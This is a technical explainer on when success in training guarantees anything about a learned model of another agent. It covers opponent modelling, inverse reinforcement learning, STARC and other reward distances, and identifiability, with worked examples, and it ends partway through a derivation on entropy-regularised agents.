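# What can be guaranteed about a learned model of an agent when training does not score the model

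## The observer, the observed agent and two different scores

Systems that act around other agents often learn a model of them. A self-driving car predicts what the driver in the next lane will do, and a tutoring program estimates what its student has misunderstood. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) describes such a model as a function that takes part of the interaction history and returns a prediction about the other agent, such as its next action, goal or beliefs. The *observer* is the system that learns, the *observed agent* is the person or system it learns about, and the *agent model* is what it has learned.

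Training usually scores the observer on a task that its agent model helps with, such as winning games or imitating a demonstrator, rather than on the model's accuracy. The observer can therefore do well in training while its agent model is wrong. In many cases, we can prove whether success in training guarantees anything about the model, either by bounding the model's error or by showing that no bound exists.

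### Returns, regret and best responses

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for learning which actions pay. At each step the world is in some *state* s, the agent takes an *action* a and receives a numerical *reward* R(s, a), and the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends on s and a. A *policy* π gives the probability of each action in each state. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over time, usually with later rewards shrunk by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example: at γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17. The expected return of a policy is

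J(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

and the *regret* of a policy is the amount by which its expected return falls short of the best available policy's.

With a second agent in the world, the observer's return depends on both agents' policies. A *best response* is a policy with the highest return against a given policy of the other agent. The observer does not know the other agent's true policy, so it responds to its agent model instead. The model affects the observer's return only through the actions the observer chooses.

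### Two research areas

*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or observed behaviour. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) credits Russell with introducing the problem in 1998. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes two reasons for solving it. Some researchers want the reward function itself, for instance to learn a person's preferences, while others want a good policy and infer the reward function in order to find one.

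Steinhardt and Evans, in a post in the AI Alignment Forum's series on value learning, set out the Bayesian version of the method. The observer knows the states, the actions and the transition probabilities, and lacks only the reward. It starts from a prior P(R) over candidate reward functions. For each candidate it works out the policy π_R that an agent with that reward would follow, normally with some noise, so that good actions are likely but not certain. It then weights each candidate by how well that policy predicts the observed pairs of state and action:

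P(R | data) ∝ P(R) · π_R(a₁ | s₁) · π_R(a₂ | s₂) · …

The rule that turns R into π_R is the *behavioural model*. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the observer has to assume one before inference can begin. Apart from the prior, a candidate's weight in this formula depends only on how well it predicts actions, and the formula does not compare R with the agent's actual reward function.

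In opponent modelling, by contrast, the observer models another player in order to respond well to it. Albrecht and Stone trace the name to early work on chess and similar games, and researchers still use it even when the other agent is a partner. In fictitious play, one of the oldest methods (1951), each player counts how often the other has taken each action, treats those frequencies as the other's policy, and plays a best response to it. Later methods also infer goals, beliefs or a general style of play. The observer may then plan against the predicted actions or pick a ready-made strategy that works against the predicted style. Petran and Edelkamp (2026), in *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, complain that researchers usually ask only whether such a system beats a baseline.

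### A high return from a wrong model

Both areas therefore involve two scores. One is the training objective J, which is the observer's return or its success at predicting or copying behaviour. The other is the model error d, which is the distance between the agent model and the observed agent under some stated measure (several are in use, and they can disagree). The question is when a high J implies a low d. A guarantee would bound d by f(ε) whenever regret is at most ε, for some function f that shrinks to zero as ε does.

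A guessing game shows that no such function exists in general. The observed agent plays Left with probability 0.6 and Right with probability 0.4, independently in every round, and the observer earns 1 for each correct guess. The observer guesses Left whenever its model gives Left a probability above one half. Observers whose models give Left probabilities of 0.6 and 0.99 therefore make the same guesses and earn an average of 0.6 a round, the highest average possible.

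The *log loss* of a model is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the action that occurred. The exact model has a log loss of about 0.67 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), which is the lowest possible value given the agent's own randomness. The 0.99 model has a log loss of about 1.85 nats. As a model's probability for Left approaches 1, its log loss grows without limit while its regret stays at zero.

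Now suppose a correct guess of Right earns 3. An observer whose model puts probability p on Left expects to earn p by guessing Left and 3(1 − p) by guessing Right, so it guesses Right whenever p is below 0.75. An observer with the 0.6 model switches to Right and earns an average of 1.2 a round, while one with the 0.99 model keeps guessing Left and earns 0.6.

| Model's probability of Left | Log loss (nats) | Guess and return, both sides pay 1 | Guess and return, Right pays 3 |
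|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 (exact) | 0.67 | Left, 0.6 | Right, 1.2 |
| 0.74 | 0.72 | Left, 0.6 | Right, 1.2 |
| 0.76 | 0.74 | Left, 0.6 | Left, 0.6 |
| 0.99 | 1.85 | Left, 0.6 | Left, 0.6 |
| 0.01 | 2.77 | Right, 0.4 | Right, 1.2 |

Under each payoff rule, the return depends only on whether the model falls above or below a single threshold. The models at 0.74 and 0.76 are almost equally accurate, but under the new payoffs, where the threshold is 0.75, the first leads to twice the return of the second. The model at 0.01 is by far the least accurate in the table, yet it leads to the best possible return because it also happens to fall below 0.75.

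Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, measured both scores in a language model. Their game is a two-action hide-and-seek of 50 rounds, in which the seeker gains 1 for matching the opponent's action and loses 1 otherwise. As in the guessing game, all forecasts on the same side of 0.5 lead to the same best response. The opponents are simulated learners, so the experimenters know the true probability of every action. Fine-tuning on recorded games, labelled with the action to take, raised the payoff of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, from −13.5 to +2.3 a match as seeker against one such opponent. A second version, which also learned to write out an estimate of the opponent's strategy, improved in both roles as well. The mean squared error of its forecasts fell from 0.168 to 0.131, but a constant guess of 0.5 would have scored 0.052. These figures are rough, because the researchers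 tested forecasts on only six histories of ten rounds and took them from the model's token probabilities, outside live play.

In IRL the training score is usually predictive accuracy, which can mislead too. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a person who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. An observer that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the actions correctly. An observer that recognises the goal could reach 100%, but small mistakes about how the tasks serve the goal can reduce its accuracy to below 99%, and then the wrong reward function gets the higher training score.

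### Objective mismatch

The general problem got its name in model-based reinforcement learning, a neighbouring field in which a system learns a *dynamics model*, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, then uses it to plan. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) pointed out that this involves two separate optimisations. Training picks the model parameters θ that maximise the log-likelihood of the recorded transitions, Σ log p_θ(s′ | s, a), and the controller picks the actions that maximise expected reward under the model. The training objective does not include reward, and Lambert and colleagues called the result *objective mismatch*.

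They trained 1,000 dynamics models for cart-pole, a standard task in which a moving cart must balance a pole, and 2,400 for a simulated running robot. On data that represented the whole range of states, likelihood and reward showed no clear relation. They then took one cart-pole model that earned a reward of 176 and searched for changes to its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98 while the likelihood improved slightly. This is the same contrast as the one between 0.74 and 0.76, but in a physical task.

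Lambert and colleagues were worried about good predictions that lead to poor control. With an agent model the worry usually runs the other way, from good performance to a poor model, and the two directions are not equally hard. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a survey that is mostly about training methods that take the eventual decision into account, quote a theorem for the easier direction. Let ε_m bound the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (the excess log loss) of the dynamics model over the situations that the data-collecting policy visits. Let ε_π bound the divergence between that policy and the policy π under evaluation, and let R_max be the largest reward in absolute size. Then

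| J_model(π) − J_true(π) | ≤ √2 γ R_max / (1 − γ)² · ( √ε_m + 2√ε_π ).

An accurate model therefore gives an accurate estimate of the return, but the model error must be very small for the bound to be useful. At γ = 0.99 the factor in front is about 14,000 R_max, while no return can exceed 100 R_max. Even with ε_π at zero, ε_m has to fall below about 0.00005 before the bound is less than 100 R_max. An inequality in the opposite direction, from return to model error, needs further assumptions, because the guessing game would violate it.

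### Four sources of the gap

*The objective may need only part of the model.* The guessing game is the clearest example, and sometimes the observer needs almost no model of the agent at all. In *RevengeBench* (2026), a benchmark in which language models try to work out an opponent's strategy from its behaviour and then beat it, one control condition gives no information about the opponent. GPT-5 won nearly as often in that condition as with full information, while weaker models clearly benefited from knowing more. A strong player's win rate is therefore poor evidence of how good its agent model is.

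Even when a model raises the return, accurate prediction may not be the reason. Petran and Edelkamp trained agents to compete for food on a small grid with limited vision, and gave some of them a network that predicts where the opponent is heading. They then blanked out the prediction during play. On the map with densely placed food, the benefit remained, which suggests that it came from steadier training rather than from anticipating the opponent during play.

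Several models may fit the same data. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* notes that infinitely many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. The trivial example is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) treats this as partial identifiability, meaning that unlimited data of a given kind narrow the reward function down to a set, and only data of another kind can narrow it further.

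*The assumptions about the agent may be wrong.* Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who walks to a café without knowing it has closed. An observer that assumes the walker has full knowledge will infer that the person likes walking, when they wanted a drink. This can happen even when the data are plentiful and the model fits them well, because the behavioural model is wrong. More observation under the same assumption can make the observer more confident of the wrong answer.

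*The data may omit some situations.* Lambert and colleagues trained cart-pole models with the target at the centre of the track and then moved the target. Control stayed good near the centre but got worse in places the training data hardly covered. A single unchanging task can hide these gaps because the observer keeps returning to states it knows. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) describes the mismatch as often acceptable for one task but critical once the environment changes. In a game, the observer's own habits create the gaps. A chess program that always opens with the same move collects no evidence about how its opponent replies to other opening moves.

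### Why an agent is harder to model than a cart and pole

Nobody can observe a person's preferences or beliefs directly, the way an experimenter can measure the angle of a pole. A test on fresh data can therefore check the actions an agent model predicts, but not the goals and beliefs behind them. Correct predictions of the next action don't establish what those goals and beliefs are, either. In the simulations by Xie and colleagues, two internal states of an opponent can give the same probability for its next action but lead it to learn differently from what happens next.

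The hidden part also matters for play. In a test on 54 decisions, Xie and colleagues replaced GPT-5.4's estimates of its opponent's beliefs with the true beliefs from the simulator. GPT-5.4 then chose the best action in 96.3% of decisions, up from 66.7%.

Agents also react. Murphy writes out the transition probabilities as one player experiences them, and the other players' policies appear inside the formula:

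T_i(s′ | s, a_i) = Σ T(s′ | s, a_i, a_j) · π_j(a_j | s), summed over the other player's actions a_j.

If π_j changes, player i faces a different environment, even though the rules of the game are the same. The equations governing a pole on a cart do not depend on what the controller has learned, but an opponent that keeps losing may change its play. An agent model that was initially accurate can therefore become wrong because the observer exploited it. Albrecht and Stone report that early methods assumed fixed behaviour to avoid this complication. More recent methods allow the observed agent to adapt to varying degrees.

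## Measures of model quality, from the right best action to the right reward

How much an error in an agent model matters depends on how the observer will use the model. An observer who wants to recommend a user's favourite film only needs to know which film that is. If that film becomes unavailable, the observer also needs to know whether the runner-up is nearly as good or not worth offering. Researchers therefore measure the distance between an estimated reward function and the true one in several ways, some much stricter than others.

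### Three distances

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) uses three distances, ordered from weak to strong. They are easiest to define when an agent repeatedly chooses from the same actions in a single unchanging state. A reward function is then a list with one number for each action. R* is the observed agent's true reward function, and R is the observer's estimate.

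The *best-response distance* is the reward the observer would lose by acting on its estimate. If a_R is the action that R ranks highest, the distance is

D_BR = max_a R*(a) − R*(a_R).

It is zero whenever the estimate has the right best action, however wrong the other numbers are.

The *KL distance* compares the behaviour that the two reward functions would produce in a *Boltzmann-rational* agent, which chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β R(a)). The *rationality parameter* β sets how reliably the agent picks better actions. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and at high β it almost always takes the best action. If π_R is the resulting policy, the distance is

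D_KL = Σ π_R(a) ln( π_R(a) / π_R*(a) ), summed over the actions a.

An estimate scores badly if it makes an action likely that the true reward function makes very unlikely.

*Norm distance* compares the reward values themselves. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest error in any one action's reward, and the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared errors.

A small norm distance guarantees that the other two are small. Suppose every reward in the estimate is within ε of the truth. The estimate is then at most ε too high for the action it ranks first and at most ε too low for the best action, so the best-response distance is at most 2ε. The log-probability of each action changes by at most 2βε, so the KL distance is at most 2βε. A small best-response distance does not guarantee a small norm distance. The reward functions (1, 0.9) and (1, 0) have the same best action, so their best-response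 distance is zero, but their ℓ∞ distance is 0.9.

### Why raw distances mislead, and how STARC corrects them

A large norm distance between two reward functions does not always mean that they rank policies differently. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, point out that multiplying a reward function by 100 can move it very far without changing its ranking of policies. Conversely, the reward functions (0.01, 0) and (−0.01, 0) are only 0.02 apart but rank every pair of policies in opposite orders. In environments with several states, some other changes also preserve the ranking, such as adding a bonus when the agent enters a state and subtracting it when the agent leaves.

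Their STARC metrics (short for Standardised Reward Comparison) remove these irrelevant differences before measuring anything. The calculation has three steps.

1. *Canonicalise.* Replace each reward function with a standard representative of all those that differ from it only by such bonuses or by how they spread the same expected reward over possible next states. One method fixes any policy π and computes, for each action, how much better it is to take that action and then follow π than to follow π from the start:

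   c(R)(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ] − V(s),

   where V(s) is the expected return of π from state s.
2. *Normalise.* Divide the result by its own size, for example its ℓ2 norm, so that scale drops out. A reward function that is indifferent between all policies becomes zero in the first step and stays there.
3. *Compare.* Measure the distance between the two results. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* takes half the ℓ2 distance, which always lies between 0 and 1.

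With a single state and a π that chooses at random, canonicalising means subtracting the average reward. The reward function (1, 0.9, 0) becomes (0.37, 0.27, −0.63), and dividing that by its length, 0.78, gives (0.47, 0.34, −0.81). The table compares four estimates of this reward function.

| Estimate of (1, 0.9, 0) | Best-response distance | KL distance (β = 1) | ℓ∞ distance | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
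| (6, 5.9, 5) | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| (2, 1.8, 0) | 0 | 0.040 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 0.9) | 0 | 0.213 | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| (0.9, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.004 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

The estimates (6, 5.9, 5) and (2, 1.8, 0) have the largest norm errors, but they rank every pair of policies correctly. The estimate (1, 0, 0.9) has the right best action but swaps a close runner-up with the worst option. The KL distance is nonzero for (2, 1.8, 0) because a Boltzmann-rational agent with a fixed β makes fewer mistakes when the rewards double.

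Skalse and colleagues prove that STARC distance controls *worst-case regret*. Suppose someone replaces a policy π₁ with a policy π₂ because the estimate R rates π₂ at least as highly. If J is the expected return under the true reward function, then the loss satisfies

J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U · (max J − min J) · d(R*, R),

where d is the STARC distance and the constant U depends on the environment but not on the reward functions. A matching lower bound also holds. For every pair of reward functions, some replacement of this kind loses at least L · (max J − min J) · d(R*, R), for another positive constant L. A small STARC distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for low worst-case regret, and any other metric with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors. Geometrically, the distance behaves like the angle between the two reward functions once we ignore the directions that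 cannot change the ranking of policies.

The worst case covers switches between any two policies, including poor ones. Under the estimate (1, 0, 0.9), switching from the second action to the third appears to gain 0.9 but actually loses 0.9, when the whole range of returns is only 1. The best-response distance does not capture this error because an observer free to take the first action would never make the switch. STARC is more relevant if the best action might become unavailable, or if the observer improves its policy gradually and may stop early. STARC may be stricter than necessary for an observer that can always find and use the optimal policy.

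An earlier metric, EPIC, also has a regret bound, but the bound scales with the ℓ2 size of the reward function rather than with the range of returns. Skalse and colleagues show that the size can be very large when the range is very small, in which case the bound does not rule out even the largest possible regret. They also compared the metrics on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in random environments with 32 states and four actions. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for a comparable STARC metric. The experiment measured only the regret of optimal policies, so it tested less than the theorem covers.

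In large environments, the distance has to be estimated from samples, and the estimate can be far off. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of about 0.9 between two reward functions whose true distance was zero, because noise can only increase the estimate. The estimates for the other reward functions they tried were still in the expected order, rising to 1.7 for the exact opposite of the true one. The theorems also assume a single agent and finitely many states and actions, and the researchers leave environments with several agents to future work.

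### Observing an agent that is still learning

IRL usually assumes that the observed agent already acts almost optimally. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study an agent that is still learning which actions give high reward, such as a film viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. In each round, the agent acts and receives a reward. The observer sees the action but not the reward, and produces a new estimate R_t from the actions so far. Each distance is now summed over T rounds. A guarantee is useful if it shows that this total grows more slowly than T, because the average error per round then shrinks to zero.

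It makes little difference whether the observer has to produce an estimate in every round or only at the end. To get one final estimate under a norm distance, it can average its earlier ones without increasing the error. Under the best-response distance, it can take the action that its estimates recommended most often, which multiplies the error by at most the number of actions. Conversely, an observer that can make a good final estimate can repeat the procedure every round, which multiplies its total error by at most about ln T.

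The results depend on what the observer can assume about the agent. A *no-regret* learner has a total regret of at most f(T) over T rounds, where f(T)/T shrinks to zero. If f(T) = √T, total regret is at most 100 over 10,000 rounds, or an average of 0.01 a round. A *Boltzmann-rational* learner follows the Boltzmann policy for its current estimate of the rewards, and this estimate approaches the true rewards over time. When there are several states, the observer predicts *action values* instead of rewards. An action value is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes a given action in a given state and acts optimally afterwards.

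| Distance | No-regret, one state | No-regret, several states | Boltzmann-rational, one state | Boltzmann-rational, several states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-response | Guarantee: 1 + f(T) | Guarantee: number of states + f(T) | Open (conjecture) | Open (conjecture) |
| KL | Impossible | Impossible | Open (conjecture) | Open (conjecture) |
| ℓ∞ norm | Impossible | Impossible | Guarantee | Guarantee |

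### Why the agent's last action is enough for a best response

The guarantee for a no-regret learner comes from a simple observer. In the first round it guesses any action. In every later round it predicts a reward of 1 for the agent's previous action and 0 for all others. The best response to this estimate is to repeat that action, so the observer's loss in round t equals the agent's loss in round t − 1. The observer's losses over rounds 2 to T therefore sum to the agent's regret over its first T − 1 rounds, which is at most f(T). If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the first guess adds at most 1, so the total is at most 1 + f(T).

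The observer does well only because the agent does. The estimate is an absurd description of the agent's preferences. It assigns zero value to every action but one, and it changes completely whenever the agent tries a different action.

When there are several states, Abdel Sadek and colleagues let the observer remember the agent's last action in each state, and allow a loss of 1 for the first visit to each. This appears to need the further assumption that the observer can recover from an early mistake. Suppose the first move leads into one of two rooms that nobody can leave, and one room gives a reward of 1 each round while the other gives nothing. An agent that enters the rewarding room has no regret. The observer has to make its first prediction before it has seen anything, and if it guesses wrong, it also loses the reward of every later round.

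### Why a no-regret learner can hide everything else

Suppose an agent always plays the first of two actions, and the true reward function is either (1, 0.9) or (1, 0). The agent has zero regret and behaves identically under both, so no observer can tell which is true. Let x be the observer's estimate of the second reward. Its error is |x − 0.9| under the first reward function and |x| under the second, and these two errors add up to at least 0.9. For at least one of the two reward functions, the error therefore averages at least 0.45 a round, or at least 450 in total over 1,000 rounds. The published proof uses a different pair, in which either all actions are equally good or only the first has any value.

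The same agent shows that the KL distance need not shrink to zero with more data. At β = 1, a Boltzmann-rational agent would play the first action with probability 0.525 under (1, 0.9) and 0.731 under (1, 0). Whatever probability the observer's estimate implies, it differs from one of these by at least 0.103. With two actions, the KL distance is at least twice the square of the difference between the probabilities (a case of Pinsker's inequality), so under one of the reward functions it averages at least 0.021 nats a round. More data cannot reduce this because every round looks the same to the observer.

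The two reward functions in this two-action example have a STARC distance of zero, because subtracting their averages gives (0.05, −0.05) and (0.5, −0.5), and the second is ten times the first. With a third action, reward functions that share a best action can differ in more than scale. An agent that always plays the first action has zero regret under both (1, 0.9, 0) and (1, 0, 0.9), but their STARC distance is 0.82, so any estimate of the reward is at least 0.41 away from one of them. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that a single state with two actions is the only kind of environment in which knowing all the optimal actions always determines the ranking of policies.

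### What the observer gains by knowing how the agent learns

The impossibility result covers every no-regret learner, including one that gets everything right from the start. Most learners have to explore. In *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) ask what that exploration reveals. The agent faces a *bandit* problem, a repeated choice between actions whose random rewards have unknown averages. The observer sees only the sequence of choices and tries to estimate the averages.

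Even if an agent explores, its choices may not reveal how much better one action is than another. An *explore-then-commit* agent chooses at random for about T^(2/3) rounds and then sticks with the action that has done best. Its regret is of order T^(2/3), so it is a no-regret learner. But its random choices don't depend on the rewards, and its final choice depends only on which action did best.

An observer can learn far more from a *successive elimination* agent. This agent tries all remaining actions in turn and drops one as soon as its average reward falls two confidence widths below the highest average. In the standard version, the width after n tries of each action is √(2 ln T / n). An observer that knows this rule can see when the agent drops an action and conclude that the gap is about two widths. If T is 10,000 and the agent drops an action after 200 tries, the width is 0.30 and the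 gap is about 0.61. If it takes 2,000 tries, the gap is about 0.19. Guo and colleagues derive a similar method for *upper confidence bound* agents, which choose the action with the highest plausible average.

They also prove a limit that holds for every learning algorithm, even if the observer knows the algorithm exactly. If the agent is expected to try an action n times, the observer's error in estimating that action's average reward cannot, in the worst case, be much smaller than 1/√n. Their methods reach this limit up to a logarithmic factor. With two actions, the error is roughly proportional to √(Δ / regret), where Δ is the gap between their average rewards. Halving the error therefore takes an agent with four times the regret, so an observer can learn less about how bad an agent's mistakes were if the agent stops making them quickly.

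These guarantees don't contradict the impossibility result because they rely on knowing the agent's algorithm, including its settings. If the observer knows the type of algorithm but not the constants in its confidence widths, it can still recover the gaps up to a common factor, which leaves a large norm error but a STARC distance near zero.

Other researchers assume that the agent improves its policy by following the gradient of its return. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020), the observer sees the parameters of successive policies and looks for a reward function that explains each update. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) does not require access to the parameters, but assumes that the agent's learning rate is small and known to the observer.

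### Why a Boltzmann-rational learner's mistakes carry information

A Boltzmann-rational agent takes every action with a nonzero probability that depends on the reward. At β = 5, an agent with rewards (1, 0.9) takes the second action in about 38% of rounds, while one with rewards (1, 0) takes it in about 0.7%. These two reward functions were indistinguishable before, but they now produce very different records.

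The observer used by Abdel Sadek and colleagues counts actions and works backwards. Let p_t(a) be the share of earlier rounds in which the agent took action a. The estimate is

R_t(a) = (1/β) · ( ln p_t(a) − the average of ln p_t over all actions ) + constant.

The constant fixes the sum of the rewards, which the researchers assume is the same for the estimated and true rewards. Without this assumption, the norm distance would be meaningless, because adding the same amount to every reward leaves the policy unchanged. If the agent takes the second action 378 times in 1,000 rounds, the estimated gap is (1/5) · ln(622/378), or about 0.10. If the agent takes that action only 7 times, the gap is about 0.99.

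Two things can make the estimate wrong. The counts are random, and the agent's own idea of its rewards is inaccurate at first. Let f(t) bound the agent's total error about its own rewards over t rounds. With probability at least 1 − δ, the observer's total ℓ∞ error is at most

Σ (1/κ_t) · [ (2/β) · √( 2 ln(2A(T − 1)/δ) / (t − 1) ) + f(t − 1)/(t − 1) ],

where A is the number of actions and κ_t is the smallest probability of any action, either in the counts or in the true Boltzmann policy. If f(t) grows like √t and κ_t stays away from zero, the total grows only slightly faster than √T, so the average error vanishes. The result for several states has the same form, but it gives less weight to states the agent rarely visits.

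The factor 1/κ_t can be very large. If the agent had taken the rare action 14 times instead of 7, the estimated gap would have been 0.85 instead of 0.99. Seven extra plays of the common action, 385 instead of 378, would have changed the estimate by less than 0.01. At β = 10, an action that is worse than the best by 1 comes up about once in 22,000 rounds. The sum also starts only after the agent has tried every action at least once, so the bound does not cover what may be a long early period. A more rational agent therefore gives the observer less information, just as a low-regret agent does in the bandit problem. Unless all its actions are equally good, an agent with a fixed β keeps making mistakes at a constant rate, so it is never a no-regret learner.

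The open entries in the table are also open because of rare actions. With one state, the inequalities above already show that a small norm error implies small KL and best-response distances, but the resulting bounds contain the same factor 1/κ_t. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture a bound on the total KL distance of order β√(A·T), which would not grow as actions become rarer. They also state that a total KL distance of f(T) would give a total best-response distance of order f(T), but their proof supports only √(T·f(T)), unless the constant may depend on the reward function. For example, if two actions differ by 0.1 and the estimate barely ranks them in the wrong order, the KL distance at β = 1 is about 0.00125 while the loss is 0.1. If the difference is 0.01, the KL distance is 100 times smaller but the loss is only ten times smaller. With a KL total of order √T, the best-response total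 would be of order T^(3/4), which still grows more slowly than T.

The Boltzmann assumption is much stronger than it may look. The agent's estimates have to converge for every action, including those it rarely tries, and the probability of a mistake has to fall at exactly the exponential rate as the loss in value grows. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational agent would need perfect estimates of its action values, so the model does not capture the limits of human reasoning. It does not model exploration either, so they have to assume separately that the agent learns.

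The observer also has to know β. If the true β is 5 and the observer assumes 2.5, it will infer gaps twice as large as the true ones, and more data will not correct them. The ranking of policies is still right, and the STARC distance is zero. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that a wrong β is the only error in the Boltzmann assumption that is guaranteed to preserve the ranking.

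## What complete knowledge of behaviour leaves undetermined

Suppose the observer has the right behavioural model, with the right β, and enough data to know the agent's policy and the transition probabilities exactly. It may still be unable to tell which reward function the agent has.

### Which rewards make a policy optimal

Ng and Russell (2000) settled the simplest case, in which the agent is optimal and the reward depends only on the state. Write the reward function as a list R with one number per state. Let P_π be the matrix of transition probabilities when the agent follows its policy π, and P_a the matrix when it takes action a in every state. As Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result, π is optimal exactly when

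(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 for every action a,

where the inequality has to hold in every state. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R equals R + γP_πR + γ²P_π²R + …, which is the expected return of π from each state. Multiplying it by P_π gives the return the agent can expect from its next state if it follows π, and multiplying it by P_a gives the same quantity if it takes action a once and then returns to π. The condition therefore says that no single departure from π would leave the agent better off.

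Any constant reward, including zero, satisfies the condition because the agent earns the same wherever it goes.

Behaviour can also fail to distinguish less trivial rewards, as with the agent that always plays the first of three actions. Suppose an agent can walk between three rooms, A, B and C, and always goes to C and stays there. The condition then reduces to R(C) ≥ R(A) and R(C) ≥ R(B). The rewards (0, 0.9, 1) and (0.9, 0, 1) for A, B and C both satisfy it, but they rank A and B in opposite orders.

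Amin and Singh separate these two problems. They use the term *representational unidentifiability* for the constant rewards and for changes of unit or starting point (multiplying every reward by the same positive number or adding a constant), which STARC distance also ignores. *Experimental unidentifiability* is the problem with rooms A and B, which a different experiment would resolve. If someone locks room C, an agent with the first reward function goes to B and an agent with the second goes to A. No experiment can exclude the zero reward, because an agent indifferent to everything may behave in any way. Amin and Singh therefore require an IRL method to find the reward function, up to units and starting point, only when the true one is not constant.

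With finite data, the observer also has to estimate the transition probabilities. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider environments where some reward function makes the observed policy better than every alternative by a margin m. With n states and k actions, their method needs on the order of (n²/m²) · log(nk) samples to find a reward function that makes the policy optimal in the real environment, so halving the margin quadruples the data needed. If the policy can at best tie with some alternative, no finite number of samples is enough, because even the smallest estimation error can result in a reward function that makes the alternative better. Even when it succeeds, the method guarantees only a reward function that fits the policy, which need not be the agent's own.

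### Matching the demonstrator's return

An observer that only wants to perform as well as the demonstrator may not need to resolve any of this. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of k known features of the state, R*(s) = w*·φ(s). In driving, the features might record whether the car is in the middle lane or has just hit something. Each feature lies between 0 and 1, and the absolute values of the unknown weights sum to at most 1. The *feature expectations* of a policy are the discounted totals of each feature that it can expect to collect:

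μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γ φ(s₁) + γ² φ(s₂) + … ].

The expected return of π is then w*·μ(π). If μ_E denotes the demonstrator's feature expectations, and the observer finds a policy π with ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖₂ ≤ ε, then

| w·μ(π) − w·μ_E | ≤ ‖w‖₂ · ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖₂ ≤ ε

for every permitted w, including the true one. The observer does not need to know which w that is.

To find such a policy, Abbeel and Ng use the following procedure.

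1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy on the list by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, compute the optimal policy for those weights, add it to the list and return to step 2.

When the procedure stops, some random mixture of the policies on the list has feature expectations within ε of the demonstrator's. Step 2 is a form of IRL, but its weights are used only to generate the next policy, and Abbeel and Ng state that the weights need not recover the true reward.

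On a road where only the right lane has a view of the river, every policy collects equal amounts of the features "in the right lane" and "sees the river". A driver who likes the lane and a driver who likes the view could both have feature expectations of (80, 80). An observer whose policy achieves (79.5, 79.5) gets a return within 0.5 of either driver's, measured by that driver's own preferences, even if it doesn't know which driver it watched. This guarantee holds only on this road. It doesn't require the demonstrator to be optimal, so the observer may also match the demonstrator's mistakes.

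The observer has to estimate μ_E from recorded trajectories. Abbeel and Ng prove that 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ) trajectories are enough for the guarantee to hold with probability at least 1 − δ. With k = 64 features, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, this formula gives about 10 million trajectories for an error of at most 1 in a return that cannot exceed 100. If the true reward is not exactly a weighted sum of the features, the extra loss is at most proportional to the largest difference between the two in any state.

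### Every reward function that fits a noisy agent

The observer could use a Boltzmann-rational agent's mistakes to determine its rewards up to a constant when there was only one state, but more ambiguity remains when there are several.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work with an *entropy-regularised* agent. It maximises its discounted reward plus λ times the entropy of its action choices, where entropy measures how random the choices are. Let V(s) be the highest value of this combined objective that the agent can achieve from state s. The agent's policy is then

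π(a | s) = exp( [ r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] − V(s) ] / λ ).

This is a Boltzmann policy with β = 1/λ, except that the agent's action values take its own future randomness into account. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(s, a) = λ ln π(a | s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)].

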